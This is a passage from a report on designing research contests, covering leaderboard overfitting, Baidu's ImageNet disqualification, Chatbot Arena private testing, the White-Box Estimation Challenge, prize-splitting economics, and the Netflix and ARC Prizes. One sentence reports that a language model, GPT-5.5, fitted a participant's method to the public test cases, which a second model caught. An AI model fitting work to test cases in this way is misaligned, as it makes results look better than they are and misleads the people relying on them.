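They found very little overfitting. The largest of these contests drew 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores matched closely even among the top 10%. In another, with 24,532 submissions, the public scores of the top entries were too high by about 1 percentage point. In most of the 34 contests the average gap was between −2 and +2 points, and negative gaps were about as common as positive ones. The third test showed more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top entries, but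 with very large test sets even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

Five contests had much larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. Another had about 4,000 test cases, but they came from brain recordings of only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

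The attack is compatible with the Kaggle data, because it shows what an entrant could do rather than what entrants usually did. Only the private score earned money, so fitting to the public score could improve an entrant's standing only temporarily. Blum and Hardt offer another reason why entrants might not overfit, which is that an entrant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry is clearly better than the last one is in effect running the Ladder voluntarily.

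These results are about average scores, but prizes depend on rank. When many teams are within a fraction of a point of each other, a very small effect can still decide who wins.

### Testing more often than everyone else

ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs, limited teams to two test submissions a week. The organisers reported in ImageNet (2015) that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of these submissions on five days in March.

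BBC News' *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* reports that Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, while Google and Microsoft were between 4.8% and 4.94%. The organisers explained that a team that runs many tests can pick the luckiest of several nearly identical systems, and can also use the test results to choose what to work on next. They called the advantage from picking the luckiest system "small but potentially significant".

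Theory gives a rough idea of how much repeated testing can inflate a score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proved that test sets are harder to exploit when they have many categories. ImageNet had 1,000 categories and 100,000 test images. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 200 submissions could raise apparent accuracy by up to 4.5 points on a two-category test of that size, but by only about 0.2 points with 1,000 categories. Baidu's lead over its closest rival was also about 0.2 points, although this estimate doesn't show how much of the lead came from the extra tests.

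The organisers said that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked Baidu's team not to submit for 12 months. The team apologised, and Baidu fired the team's leader, according to CIO's *Baidu fires researcher involved in AI contest flap*.

Chatbot Arena ranks language models using scores that its operator, LMArena, calculates from visitors' votes. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies could test many versions of a model without breaking a rule. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased versions at once and published only the score of the one they chose to release. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the Arena.

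In a simulation, researchers estimated that a company with 20 versions to choose from would gain about 50 points. They also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real site, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain is much smaller, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it disappears as new votes come in. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. It also said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing.

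Much of the disagreement about the size of the gain is about how noisy the scores are and how much the versions really differ. If 50 versions are identical, the luckiest will score above average by about 2.25 standard deviations of a single score. LMArena's 11 points therefore imply a standard deviation of about 5. The identical copies had margins of error of around 20 points, which imply a standard deviation of about 10. With that few votes, the luckiest of 50 would gain more than 20 points. The researchers' simulation also includes real differences in quality between versions, which new votes would not remove.

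LMArena promised that when a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes. The extra votes should remove most of the luck from the score. But a company with 27 versions still has an advantage over a company with one, because it can choose the version that Arena visitors like best. Withholding the other scores also hides how well a company's models usually do, as the software developer Simon Willison objected.

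Private testing also gives entrants more data. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions instead of one, their share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained one model with no Arena data, which had a win rate of 23.5% on the ArenaHard test, and another with 70% Arena data, which had a win rate of 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself.

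### Fifty public networks

Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge looks vulnerable to overfitting compared with the Kaggle contests. AIcrowd extended it to 10 August, which allowed a team that started on the first day up to 2,700 submissions. The public test set contained 50 networks with 256 averages to estimate in each, or 12,800 numbers. Errors within a network tend to be correlated, so the effective number of test cases was probably much closer to 50.

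Luck could affect the scores of the grids of input directions that did well in Phase 1. An entrant can rotate a whole grid without changing its average accuracy over all random networks, because the random weights favour no direction, but the rotation greatly affects accuracy on any particular network. In an experiment that jamesrahenry summarises, the participant ely2sh tried ten rotations and found that a single network's error varied by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4. Rotations that did well on one half of the networks did not tend to do well on the other half.

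Those factors suggest that a network's error typically varies by about 40% from one rotation to another. Averaging over 50 networks reduces the variation to about 6%, so the best of 100 rotations would look about 14% better than average but would be no better than average on new networks. The two best published entries, from Team Puffi and kaileh57, were only 6.5% apart.

Some entrants fitted to the public networks much more directly. Anyone with a network's weights can run it on billions of inputs at home and store the averages, so the contest had no secret labels to extract. An entry only has to recognise the network and look up the answer. One participant noticed an entry that treated the public networks differently from the private ones, and AIcrowd later confirmed that some submissions were fitting to the public networks, "including their IDs and names".

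The Ladder would not have stopped this, because it limits what entrants learn from their scores, and these entrants were not relying on scores. A stored answer greatly improves the score on the public networks, so the Ladder would have reported the improvement.

AIcrowd allowed such entries but made sure they had no advantage in winning prizes. During Phase 1, it ran every submission on 50 private networks as well as the 50 public ones, so it could see which entries scored suspiciously well on the public networks. The private re-evaluation uses a third set, which AIcrowd generates from new random seeds, so an entrant gains nothing from recognising the old networks.

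Each team can nominate two entries for the re-evaluation. If it nominates none, AIcrowd uses the team's two best entries from the public leaderboard. This limit matters as much as the fresh networks do, because without it a team with 2,700 entries would have 2,700 chances to get lucky on them.

AIcrowd said in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that it would choose enough new networks to separate entries that perform similarly, but it did not fix the number in advance. If two entries' errors each vary by 40% from network to network, independently of each other, then telling apart entries that differ by 6.5% takes around 300 networks. With only 50, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 8%, larger than the difference.

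Some entrants planned for their methods to be tested on new networks. nitiz_khanal designed an entry to be "private-safe", with no stored answers. kaileh57 found that skipping more of the rarely active neurons improved results on the development networks but worsened them on 24 new ones, and so kept the more cautious setting. Such checks are easy in this contest because anyone can generate more random networks, whereas a Kaggle entrant can't collect more patient records or photographs.

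Language models that entrants use to develop methods can fit those methods to the test without the entrants intending it. According to jamesrahenry, the participant violeta recorded that GPT-5.5 fitted a method to the public test cases and that a second language model discovered this while checking the work.

AIcrowd lowered the daily submission limit for Phase 2, but each team could still make about 530 submissions. The lower limit slowed trial-and-error searching on the leaderboard but did not stop teams from using stored answers.

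### Two scores that disappeared

The two Phase 1 scores that AIcrowd later removed, 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, led the public leaderboard until mid-August. The compute penalty cannot go below 0.1, so the first entry's error was at most about 10⁻⁹. According to Pepper's published data, the noise in the official reference averages was about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. On the public networks, this entry's error was therefore close to the smallest that could be measured against the reference answers.

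Other entrants worked hard to explain these results. The participant trim_qewas compared one leading entry's public results with what a calculation could achieve if it had the true statistics at every layer, and concluded that no method based on means, covariances and similar statistics could have produced those results. Another participant, amalgonim, also ruled out several types of method. In a survey from before the final rescore, jamesrahenry treated the top of the leaderboard as the biggest open question.

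After the rescore, one of the two entrants whose entries AIcrowd removed reappeared in 32nd place with an ordinary score of 1.34 × 10⁻⁷. The 147 other entries that jamesrahenry could compare all stayed within 2% of their old scores. A search found no statement from AIcrowd about why it removed the two entries.

### Whether a leaderboard makes people work harder

A public leaderboard may lead entrants who are far behind to give up and those who are close to the leader to work harder. Without one, entrants have to guess how far behind they are. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) measured which effect is stronger, using 57 Kaggle contests with an average prize of about $30,000 and an average of 894 teams.

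All of those contests had a public leaderboard, so the economists had to estimate what would have happened without one. They built a model in which each participant repeatedly weighs the effort of making another submission against its chance of winning, and fitted the model to the contests' records. According to the model, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average. Most of the extra submissions came from the stronger participants.

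A model's predictions about contests that never took place can be wrong, so Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment. They set up 44 contests for students at the University of Illinois and randomly chose half of the contests to have a public leaderboard. Those contests again had more submissions and better top scores.

In the model, leaderboards helped most where a new submission was expensive relative to the prize, because participants stopped too early without a leaderboard. They also helped where strong participants' scores varied widely, because the lead changed often and those behind could still win. A safety contest on a new problem with many possible approaches fits the second case fairly well. We can infer little from Lemus and Marshall's averages about contests where nobody can explain the leader's score.

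More submissions also don't always mean more progress. In the Kaggle data, public and private scores had a correlation of 0.99, so extra work on the public score mostly improved the private score too. In a contest with 50 public test cases, more of that work could go into fitting those cases.

Organisers could also show a leaderboard for only part of the contest. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) found, in a theoretical model, that an organiser who wants the most total effort should withhold feedback at first, then reveal each success as soon as it happens. Participants in the model work towards a single success that comes at a random time, which is simpler than improving a score little by little. Hiding the leaderboard early on would also give entrants fewer scores to fit to. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, however, it would have made some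 problems harder to find, because participants found some of the suspicious entries, and some of the gaps in the compute meter, by reading each other's public results.

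## How the division of prize money affects effort, risk and variety

Leaderboards show entrants their rank, and the division of the prize money determines what each rank is worth. In 1902 the British statistician Francis Galton asked how an organiser should split £100 between first and second prizes, and proposed a ratio of three to one. He never said what the organiser wanted from the competition, so his answer is hard to assess. Economists have since analysed the question for organisers who want the most total work, the best single entry or a variety of approaches.

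### One prize or several

Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, looked for the division of prize money that draws the most total effort. In their model, entrants differ in ability, and each knows only their own. An entrant who puts in effort x bears a cost of c × γ(x), win or lose, where γ rises with effort and a small c means high ability. The entrant who puts in the most effort always takes first prize, the next second prize, and so on. Entrants care only about their average winnings minus their costs.

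If each extra unit of effort is no harder for entrants than the one before, an organiser who wants the most total effort should put the whole purse into one prize. This holds for any distribution of abilities. Moving money from first prize to second encourages weaker entrants, who are more likely to come second than first. But the ablest entrants work less, because winning pays less and coming second pays more. Under this condition, the effort lost from the ablest entrants always exceeds the effort gained from weaker ones.

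Several prizes can be better than one if each extra hour of effort is harder to give than the last, as it is for someone giving up more and more of their evenings. The strongest entrants are already working so hard that doing a little more is difficult, so a smaller first prize reduces their effort only modestly, while weaker entrants can still easily do more.

Moldovanu and Sela work through a case with three entrants, where the cost of effort x is c × x² and values of c are spread evenly between ½ and 1. Total effort is highest when the winner gets about 63% of the purse and the runner-up gets 37%. Their formulas imply that this split raises total effort by about 4% compared with a single prize, but that an entrant of the highest possible ability works 25% less and the best of the three efforts is 12% lower on average. A sponsor who plans to use only the winning entry would therefore do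 better with one prize, even though two produce more total effort.

Risk aversion among entrants is another reason to split the prize money. Moldovanu and Sela expected that several prizes would be best if entrants were risk-averse enough, but they did not prove it.

### A safe method and a risky one

Entrants in that model choose how hard to work but not which method to use. To see how prizes affect the choice of method, suppose ten entrants compete for a total of P in prize money. A safe method always scores 1. A risky method scores 2 with probability 0.2 and otherwise scores 0. Both methods take the same effort, and the organiser breaks ties at random.

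If nine of the ten entrants play safe and there is a single prize of P, the tenth can take the risk and win one time in five, which is worth 0.2P on average. That is twice the value of playing safe, which leads to a ten-way tie worth 0.1P. If the organiser instead splits P into five equal prizes, playing safe gives an even chance of a prize and is still worth 0.1P. The risky method still wins one time in five, but the prize is now 0.2P, so it is worth 0.04P on average, less than half as much as playing safe.

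When everyone else uses a safe method, an entrant is more likely to win a prize with a risky one if its chance of success is greater than the share of entrants who win prizes. With two equal prizes for ten entrants, a risky method with a one-in-five chance of success would be as good a choice as a safe one. With ten equal prizes for a thousand entrants, even a one-in-fifty chance would be worth taking.

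The sums change once others also take the risk, because two successful risk-takers have to share the prize or draw lots for it. With a single prize, the average winnings are:

| Other entrants taking the risk | Value of risk | Value of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200P | 0.100P |
| 3 | 0.148P | 0.073P |
| 6 | 0.113P | 0.066P |
| 8 | 0.096P | 0.084P |
| 9 | 0.100P | 0.134P |

An entrant does better by taking the risk unless all nine others have taken it. The last entrant then does better by playing safe, because there is a 13% chance that all nine gambles fail, in which case a score of 1 wins outright. The contest settles with nine risk-takers and one safe entrant, none of whom would gain by switching.

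With a single prize, the sponsor has an 87% chance of receiving at least one entry that scores 2. With five equal prizes, each entrant does better by choosing the safe method, whatever the others do, so the best score is always 1. But the average entry scores 0.46 with a single prize and 1 with five, so a sponsor who wants every entry to be usable should prefer five prizes.

Real entrants are rarely tied, and their positions affect how much risk they take. Those far behind have more reason to gamble than those with a comfortable lead, because they have little to lose. A single prize can also reward careless risks as well as bold ideas. For example, an entrant in the White-Box Estimation Challenge could leave no margin for compute overruns, or submit an entry whose accuracy depended on a lucky orientation of its inputs. If the final test set is small, some of the extra risk-taking that a single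 prize encourages will be of this useless kind.

### How many entrants to admit

Adding entrants reduces each one's chance of winning, and so reduces the reward for working hard. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) analyses research tournaments with a prize fixed in advance. In its model, each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants rises, and a sponsor does better by limiting entry.

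Che and Gale (2003) found in *Optimal Design of Research Contests* that inviting just two suppliers is optimal in a large class of contests. Each supplier develops an innovation and then names the prize it wants for it. If one supplier is more efficient, the sponsor should handicap it to keep the contest close enough for both to work hard. Che and Gale assumed that neither effort nor the quality of the result can be verified, so the sponsor can't write a contract for either.

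Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, agree that entrants put in less effort when there are more of them, but disagree that sponsors should usually limit entry. They distinguish three kinds of project. In expertise-based projects, the result depends on entrants' knowledge and effort. In ideation projects, such as designing a logo, it also depends on the sponsor's unpredictable taste. In trial-and-error projects, entrants run many experiments whose outcomes they can't predict and submit the best result.

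Trial-and-error projects show the trade-off most clearly. An entrant's chance of winning equals its share of all the trials that anyone runs. If the prize is A, a trial costs c and there are n entrants, each entrant maximises its profit by running

(A/c) × (n − 1)/n²

trials. Suppose the prize would pay for 1,000 trials. Two entrants run 250 each, ten run 90 each and a hundred run about 10 each. Each entrant does less, but the total rises from 500 to 900 and then to 990. The sponsor benefits from the total, because a trial is equally likely to produce the best result whoever runs it.

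The benefit of adding entrants soon levels off. In this model, the expected best result grows with the logarithm of the number of trials. Going from two entrants to ten raises the expected best result by 0.46 standard deviations of a single trial's result, and going from ten to a hundred adds only another 0.07.

Terwiesch and Xu proved that open entry is always optimal in ideation and trial-and-error projects for a sponsor who cares only about the best entry. It is also optimal for that sponsor in expertise-based projects if knowledge varies enough between entrants, since a larger crowd is then more likely to include an unusually good entrant. Open entry is not optimal in any of the three project types for a sponsor who cares only about the average entry. They also found that a single prize is best for ideation and trial-and-error projects, where they assume all entrants start equal.

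A sponsor can avoid some of the loss of effort. Terwiesch and Xu suggest an open first round that requires little work, followed by a second round for a few selected entrants, who would each have a good chance of winning. In small contests, the sponsor can also pay the winner in proportion to the entry's quality, which gives entrants a reason to keep improving work that is already likely to win. This brings little benefit when there are many entrants.

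### Getting entrants to try different approaches

Having many entrants helps less if they all try the same approach. Most contest models don't capture this because they treat entrants' results as independent. In *Inducing Variety*, Letina and Schmutzler model two entrants who each choose an approach, represented as a point on a line from 0 to 1. One point is the ideal approach, but nobody knows which, and an entry's quality falls in proportion to its distance from that point. They assume that the ideal is either most likely to be near the middle or equally likely to be anywhere on the line.

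With a fixed prize for the better entry, both entrants choose the exact middle. If one stood at 0.25 and the other at 0.75, either could win more often by moving closer to its rival. But the sponsor would prefer them to spread out. If the ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the nearer entry is on average 0.125 away from it when the entries are at 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 0.25 when both are in the middle.

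Letina and Schmutzler's solution is a bonus tournament. After everyone has seen the quality of both entries, each entrant asks for either a low price or a high one, and the sponsor chooses the entry that offers better value. The winner can get the high price only by beating its rival by a wide margin. An entrant that moves towards its rival wins more often, but can no longer win by enough to earn the bonus. With a suitable bonus, entrants at 0.25 and 0.75 have no reason to move. In the evenly spread case, the sponsor pays the bonus half the time. If that does not cover the entrants' costs, the sponsor also pays both a subsidy.

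With more than three entrants, a fixed prize produces some variety, though less than is ideal. Adding a second prize reduces variety because more entrants then duplicate one another's approaches. Splitting the prize money several ways can therefore discourage variety as well as risk.

These results depend on entrants agreeing about which approaches look promising. Letina and Schmutzler acknowledge that if entrants disagree, even a fixed prize will produce variety. They also assume that all approaches cost about the same. If the most obvious approach is much cheaper than the others, it is impossible to get entrants to try different ones. This is a concern in a contest like the White-Box Estimation Challenge, where a sampler is much quicker to get working than a new method of calculation.

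Phase 1 of that challenge produced the clustering the model predicts, with several teams using the same grid of 66,048 input directions. Shared write-ups and similar advice from language models could explain this equally well. An organiser could try a version of the bonus by paying the winner extra for beating the runner-up by, say, a factor of two. But a leader would then have a strong reason to keep the method secret, since anyone who copied it would wipe out the margin.

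### What happened in programming and logo contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tests the effect of extra rivals using programming contests run by the company TopCoder. In its regular contests, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divided them into online rooms of up to 20 people. Every room had the same problems, but entrants competed for rank and any prizes only within their own room. Room sizes varied because the number of entrants was not an exact multiple of 20 and some failed to turn up. This allowed the researchers to compare larger and smaller rooms working on the same problem.

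Their data cover 645 problems from 2001 to 2007, with 9,661 combinations of room and problem. They adjusted for the skill ratings of the people in each room. They measured a problem's uncertainty by how many labels TopCoder gave it for the kinds of knowledge it required, such as geometry or graph theory. Problems with one label usually had a standard solution, while those with several often did not. The highest-rated person in the room also seemed less likely to win on problems with several labels, though that difference was not statistically significant.

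Each additional competitor changed the scores in a room by the following amounts, on problems typically worth 250, 500 or 1,000 points:

| Type of problem | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One kind of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several kinds of knowledge | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Five extra rivals thus lowered the average score by about 23 points, or 8% of the overall average of 283. Across all problems, the top score hardly changed, which suggests that the greater chance of an exceptional entry roughly offset the loss of effort. On routine problems, extra rivals lowered the top score too.

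The gain on uncertain problems is the weakest of these results. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 2 points either way, so the true effect on the top score could be zero. There is much better evidence that extra rivals do less harm on uncertain problems than on routine ones.

Boudreau and colleagues inferred effort from scores. Everyone had the same 75 minutes, so lower effort would have to mean less concentration. The programmers could see who else was in the room, and larger groups may have lowered scores by making some programmers nervous. Entrants could also attack each other's solutions after the programming phase, but that does not explain the lower scores, because scores from before the attacks fell by the same amount.

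Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the results are little evidence about the difference between ten entrants and a thousand, or about contests that last for months.

In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2018) used commercial logo design competitions to study how competition affects the choice between improving an old idea and trying a new one. He measured originality from the content of the designs. Stronger competition led designers to produce original, untested ideas instead of adjusting their earlier work, but very heavy competition led them to stop putting effort into the contest.

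When rivals are strong, a small improvement to a safe entry is unlikely to win, so a gamble becomes more attractive. But each gamble is worth less as more entrants take one. In the example of the ten entrants, a risk-taker can expect 0.2P if alone, but only 0.096P if eight others also gamble. If building the risky method takes time worth 0.1P, the ninth risk-taker would do better to stay out. A sponsor who wants new methods needs enough competition to make small improvements unrewarding, but not so much that good entrants leave.

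In logo contests, unlike most safety contests, the winner depends on a client's taste. A designer can't know beforehand whether the client will like a strange idea, but someone estimating a neural network's outputs can test an idea and discard it before submitting. Being able to test makes experiments less risky and may weaken the effect that Gross found.

### Reputation, shared goals and entries written by AI

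Prize money is the only reward in most of these models, but many entrants also want other rewards. Only about a third of TopCoder's regular contests offered cash. Boudreau and colleagues found that extra rivals also lowered average scores in the unpaid contests, where each additional rival reduced the average by 5.7 points. High ratings brought status and job prospects, and companies including Google and Microsoft encouraged some applicants to get a TopCoder rating.

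An organiser can split the prize money five ways but has little control over who gets the attention. Suppose first place in the ten-entrant example also brings a reputation worth R, and the other nine play safe. With five equal prizes, a risky entry is worth 0.04P + 0.2R and a safe one 0.1P + 0.1R, so the risky entry is worth more if R is more than 0.6P. Boudreau and colleagues describe a large gap in reputation between first place and every other place, so contests with modest prizes may effectively have a single prize however the organisers divide the money.

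Some people enter safety contests because they care about the problem. They may submit a method they expect to rank low because they think the sponsor needs that kind of work. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry and Keenan Pepper's sampling-free estimator in Phase 1 both look like examples, although both could also have won the judged prize. Changing how the score prizes are divided may make little difference to entrants like these.

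Language models also change the cost of entering. In the trial-and-error model, halving the cost of a trial doubles the number each entrant runs, so the sponsor gets a better result for the same prize. If trials become a hundred times cheaper, the expected best result improves by about 3.6 standard deviations of a single trial. This figure assumes that the trials are independent and the organiser can measure each result exactly. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold when many entrants ask similar models for ideas and test them on the same 50 networks.

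Cheap AI labour also weakens the case for several prizes. Moldovanu and Sela found that splitting the purse can help when each extra hour of effort is harder to supply than the last, as it is for people who are running out of free evenings and weekends. An entrant who buys AI time at a fixed price pays roughly the same for each extra hour, and in their model that favours a single prize. Entrants with large computing budgets would then have an advantage, much as able entrants do in the model.

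A sponsor may not need a contest for trial-and-error work. Terwiesch and Xu showed that a sponsor should run the trials itself if they cost it no more than they cost the entrants. A safety organisation with access to the same language models as the entrants can do its own hill-climbing. But it can't easily reproduce the range of knowledge and ideas that outsiders bring, which is a reason to set problems where unusual expertise matters more than the number of attempts.

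### Work that the score does not measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a strong bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others. Teachers paid by test results, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. When the unmeasured work is essential, the employer may do best with a weak bonus or a flat salary. That conclusion assumes people will do some of the work without a bonus.

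Their model has one employee and no rivals, but a contest entrant faces a similar choice. Suppose an hour spent tuning an entry adds $50 to the entrant's expected score prize, while an hour spent finding out why the method works adds to the entrant's reputation by an amount worth $20. The entrant will spend every hour tuning. Adding a judged prize that raises the value of an hour of explanation to $30 will not change this, because tuning still brings $50. Halving the score prize alone will not change it either, because tuning still brings $25 and explanation only $20. If the organizers do both, explanation brings $30 and tuning $25, so the entrant switches to explanation. In practice, the first hours of either task usually bring more than later ones, so entrants divide their time, but larger score prizes still move hours towards tuning.

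Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A safety organisation could do this by running a contest for accurate methods and then paying researchers, through grants or salaries, to study the best entries. The researchers would need access to the winning code, so a sponsor could make sharing it a condition of the prize.

Most models of research contests measure the sponsor's benefit by the quality of the entry it uses. Terwiesch and Xu also consider a sponsor that benefits from the average entry, perhaps by combining several, but they still measure each entry by a single number. Neither approach covers a sponsor looking for ideas it does not yet know exist. The Alignment Research Center was partly in that position. It could have learned more from the entry ranked fiftieth than from the winner if the lower-ranked entrant had found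 a better way to track errors through a deep network but had not made it efficient. No division of the score prizes would reward that entrant without also rewarding everyone who ranked higher.

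## What accuracy targets and compute limits produced in the Netflix Prize and the ARC Prize

A sponsor can set a target score in advance and pay whoever reaches it, instead of paying by rank. Two machine-learning contests outside AI safety have done this for long enough to show what kinds of submissions such a target attracts. The Netflix Prize ran from 2006 to 2009. The ARC Prize, a yearly contest on visual reasoning puzzles, began in 2024 and is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center.

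### A million dollars for 10%

In 2006 Netflix rented DVDs by post and recommended films based on customers' ratings of one to five stars. That October it published about 100 million ratings that 480,000 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict further ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch.

Netflix measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE used in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. If a customer gave three films 4, 2 and 5 stars and a team predicted 3.5, 3 and 4.5, the squared errors would be 0.25, 1 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.5 and an RMSE of about 0.71. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the ratings that decided the prize, so the target was 0.8572.

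Teams could submit predictions at most once a day for 2.8 million ratings that Netflix had withheld. Netflix used half of those ratings to score the public leaderboard and the other half to decide the prize, and teams did not know which were which.

A team could work for years without reaching 10%, so Netflix also offered a progress prize of $50,000 each year. It went to the best entry so far, if that entry beat the previous year's winner by at least 1% and the team published its method. BellKor, a team of researchers at AT&T Labs, won in 2007 with an improvement of 8.43% on Cinematch. BellKor then joined an Austrian team, BigChaos, and they won in 2008 with 9.44%.

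In June 2009 these two teams and a third, Pragmatic Theory, passed 10% on the leaderboard as BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. The rules then gave everyone else 30 days to do better. Many of their rivals merged into one team, The Ensemble. Both teams finished with an RMSE of 0.8567, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier.

### Why blends of models win

Teams merged because averaging two models usually reduces squared error. Suppose a customer's true rating is 4 stars and two models predict 3.2 and 4.4. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16. The average prediction is 3.8, with a squared error of 0.04.

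If the second model had predicted 3.6, both would have been too low. The average would be 3.4, with a squared error of 0.36, which is worse than the second model alone but still better than the 0.40 that the two models' squared errors average. For any two predictions a and b,

squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (a − b)²/4.

The more two equally accurate models disagree, the more a team gains by averaging their predictions. If both models have mean squared error m and their errors have correlation ρ, the average has mean squared error m(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the mean squared error when the models' errors are uncorrelated, but doesn't reduce it when they always make the same mistakes.

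A team blending two models should give more weight to the better one. If their errors are unrelated, the best weights are inversely proportional to the mean squared errors. This accounts for the 25% improvement from the White-Box Estimation Challenge's blend of 75% covariance propagation and 25% sampling. Those weights are best if sampling's mean squared error is three times that of covariance propagation, and the blend's error is then 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3, or 0.75 times that of covariance propagation.

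The Netflix models' errors were strongly correlated because all the models had learned from the same ratings. According to a 2012 post on Netflix's technology blog by Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked on recommendations there, the two best models in BellKor's 2007 entry had RMSEs of 0.8914 and 0.8990, and a blend of the two had about 0.88. If the blend weighted them roughly equally, their errors had a correlation of around 0.93. Blending still raised the improvement on Cinematch from about 6.3% to about 7.5%.

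More models bring smaller and smaller gains. With k equally accurate models and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the average has a mean squared error of m(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). Setting m to 0.8 and ρ to 0.93, close to the figures for those two models, gives:

| Models averaged | RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 0.879 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.866 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.863 | 9.4% |

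In this simplified case, no number of similar models would reach 10%. A team needed models that made different mistakes, and the quickest way to find them was to look to another team. In its account of the 2007 entry, BellKor likewise recommended looking for substantially different approaches over refining a single one.

Teams also had little reason to discard a weak model. Blending a weaker model with a better one reduces the error whenever the correlation between their errors is below the better model's RMSE divided by the weaker one's. A model with an RMSE of 0.95, hardly better than Cinematch, can therefore improve one with 0.89 if the correlation is below about 0.94. BellKor's 2007 entry combined 107 sets of predictions, and the winning entry of 2009 blended hundreds of models.

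### What Netflix used

Netflix put two of those models into service, matrix factorisation and a restricted Boltzmann machine, according to Amatriain and Basilico. Matrix factorisation gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers learned from the ratings. To predict a rating, it multiplies each of the customer's numbers by the film's matching number and adds up the results. One pair of numbers might roughly track how much the customer likes violence and how violent the film is, although nobody specifies in advance what the numbers stand for. An entrant writing as Simon Funk published a simple version on a blog in December 2006, while near the top of the leaderboard. The restricted Boltzmann machine is a small neural network that learns which ratings tend to occur together.

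Both models needed more work before Netflix could use them. The entrants had built them to handle 100 million ratings, but Netflix had over 5 billion, and the models could not adjust as customers added new ratings.

Netflix never used the full winning blend. Its engineers tested some of the newer methods and judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. By 2012 many customers were also streaming films, so Netflix could see what they watched and when they stopped, and predicting star ratings had become a smaller part of making recommendations.

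The two models Netflix used came from the first year's competition for a $50,000 prize. They account for about 7.5 points of that year's 8.43% improvement in accuracy, so the other 105 sets of predictions added only about one point. Over the next two years, teams competing for the $1 million prize improved accuracy by another 1.6 points.

BellKor's Yehuda Koren still found in 2008 that small improvements in RMSE could noticeably improve which films came at the top of a customer's list. The larger problem was that teams submitted predictions rather than programs, and could compute them in any way they liked. A 107-part blend that took weeks to run scored the same as an equally accurate fast one, so a small gain was worth having however much computing time it took.

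### The ARC Prize's rules

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by filling in enclosed shapes or completing a pattern. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is right. Each puzzle follows a different rule, so memorising old puzzles should help little.

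ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets the 2026 target at 85% on a private set of puzzles. Entrants submit a program through Kaggle, and it runs without internet access. They must publish their code and methods to win a prize.

The offline rule stops an entry from sending the puzzles to a commercial language model, which keeps the puzzles secret and restricts entrants to models they can download. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) explains that an entry has twelve hours on four L4 GPUs, fairly modest chips with 24 GB of memory each, to attempt 240 hidden puzzles. This is equivalent to twelve minutes on one GPU per puzzle. Scores on half of the puzzles appear on the public leaderboard, and scores on the other, private half decide the final ranking.

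These are hard caps, like those in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, so an entry earns no extra points for using less. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver with no neural network that spends 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles. The third-placed entry in 2025 scored about the same on the private puzzles but cost over 5,000 times as much. The contest gave no credit for this saving, but the solver left nearly all of the twelve hours free, and Case and Danger used that time to run the 2025 winner's solver as well. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

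The gain from combining them is uncertain. Nguyen and Trinh ran the 2025 winner's released model by itself and got an average of 28.96%. Repeated runs of an identical entry had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a difference of 2.6 points could easily be luck.

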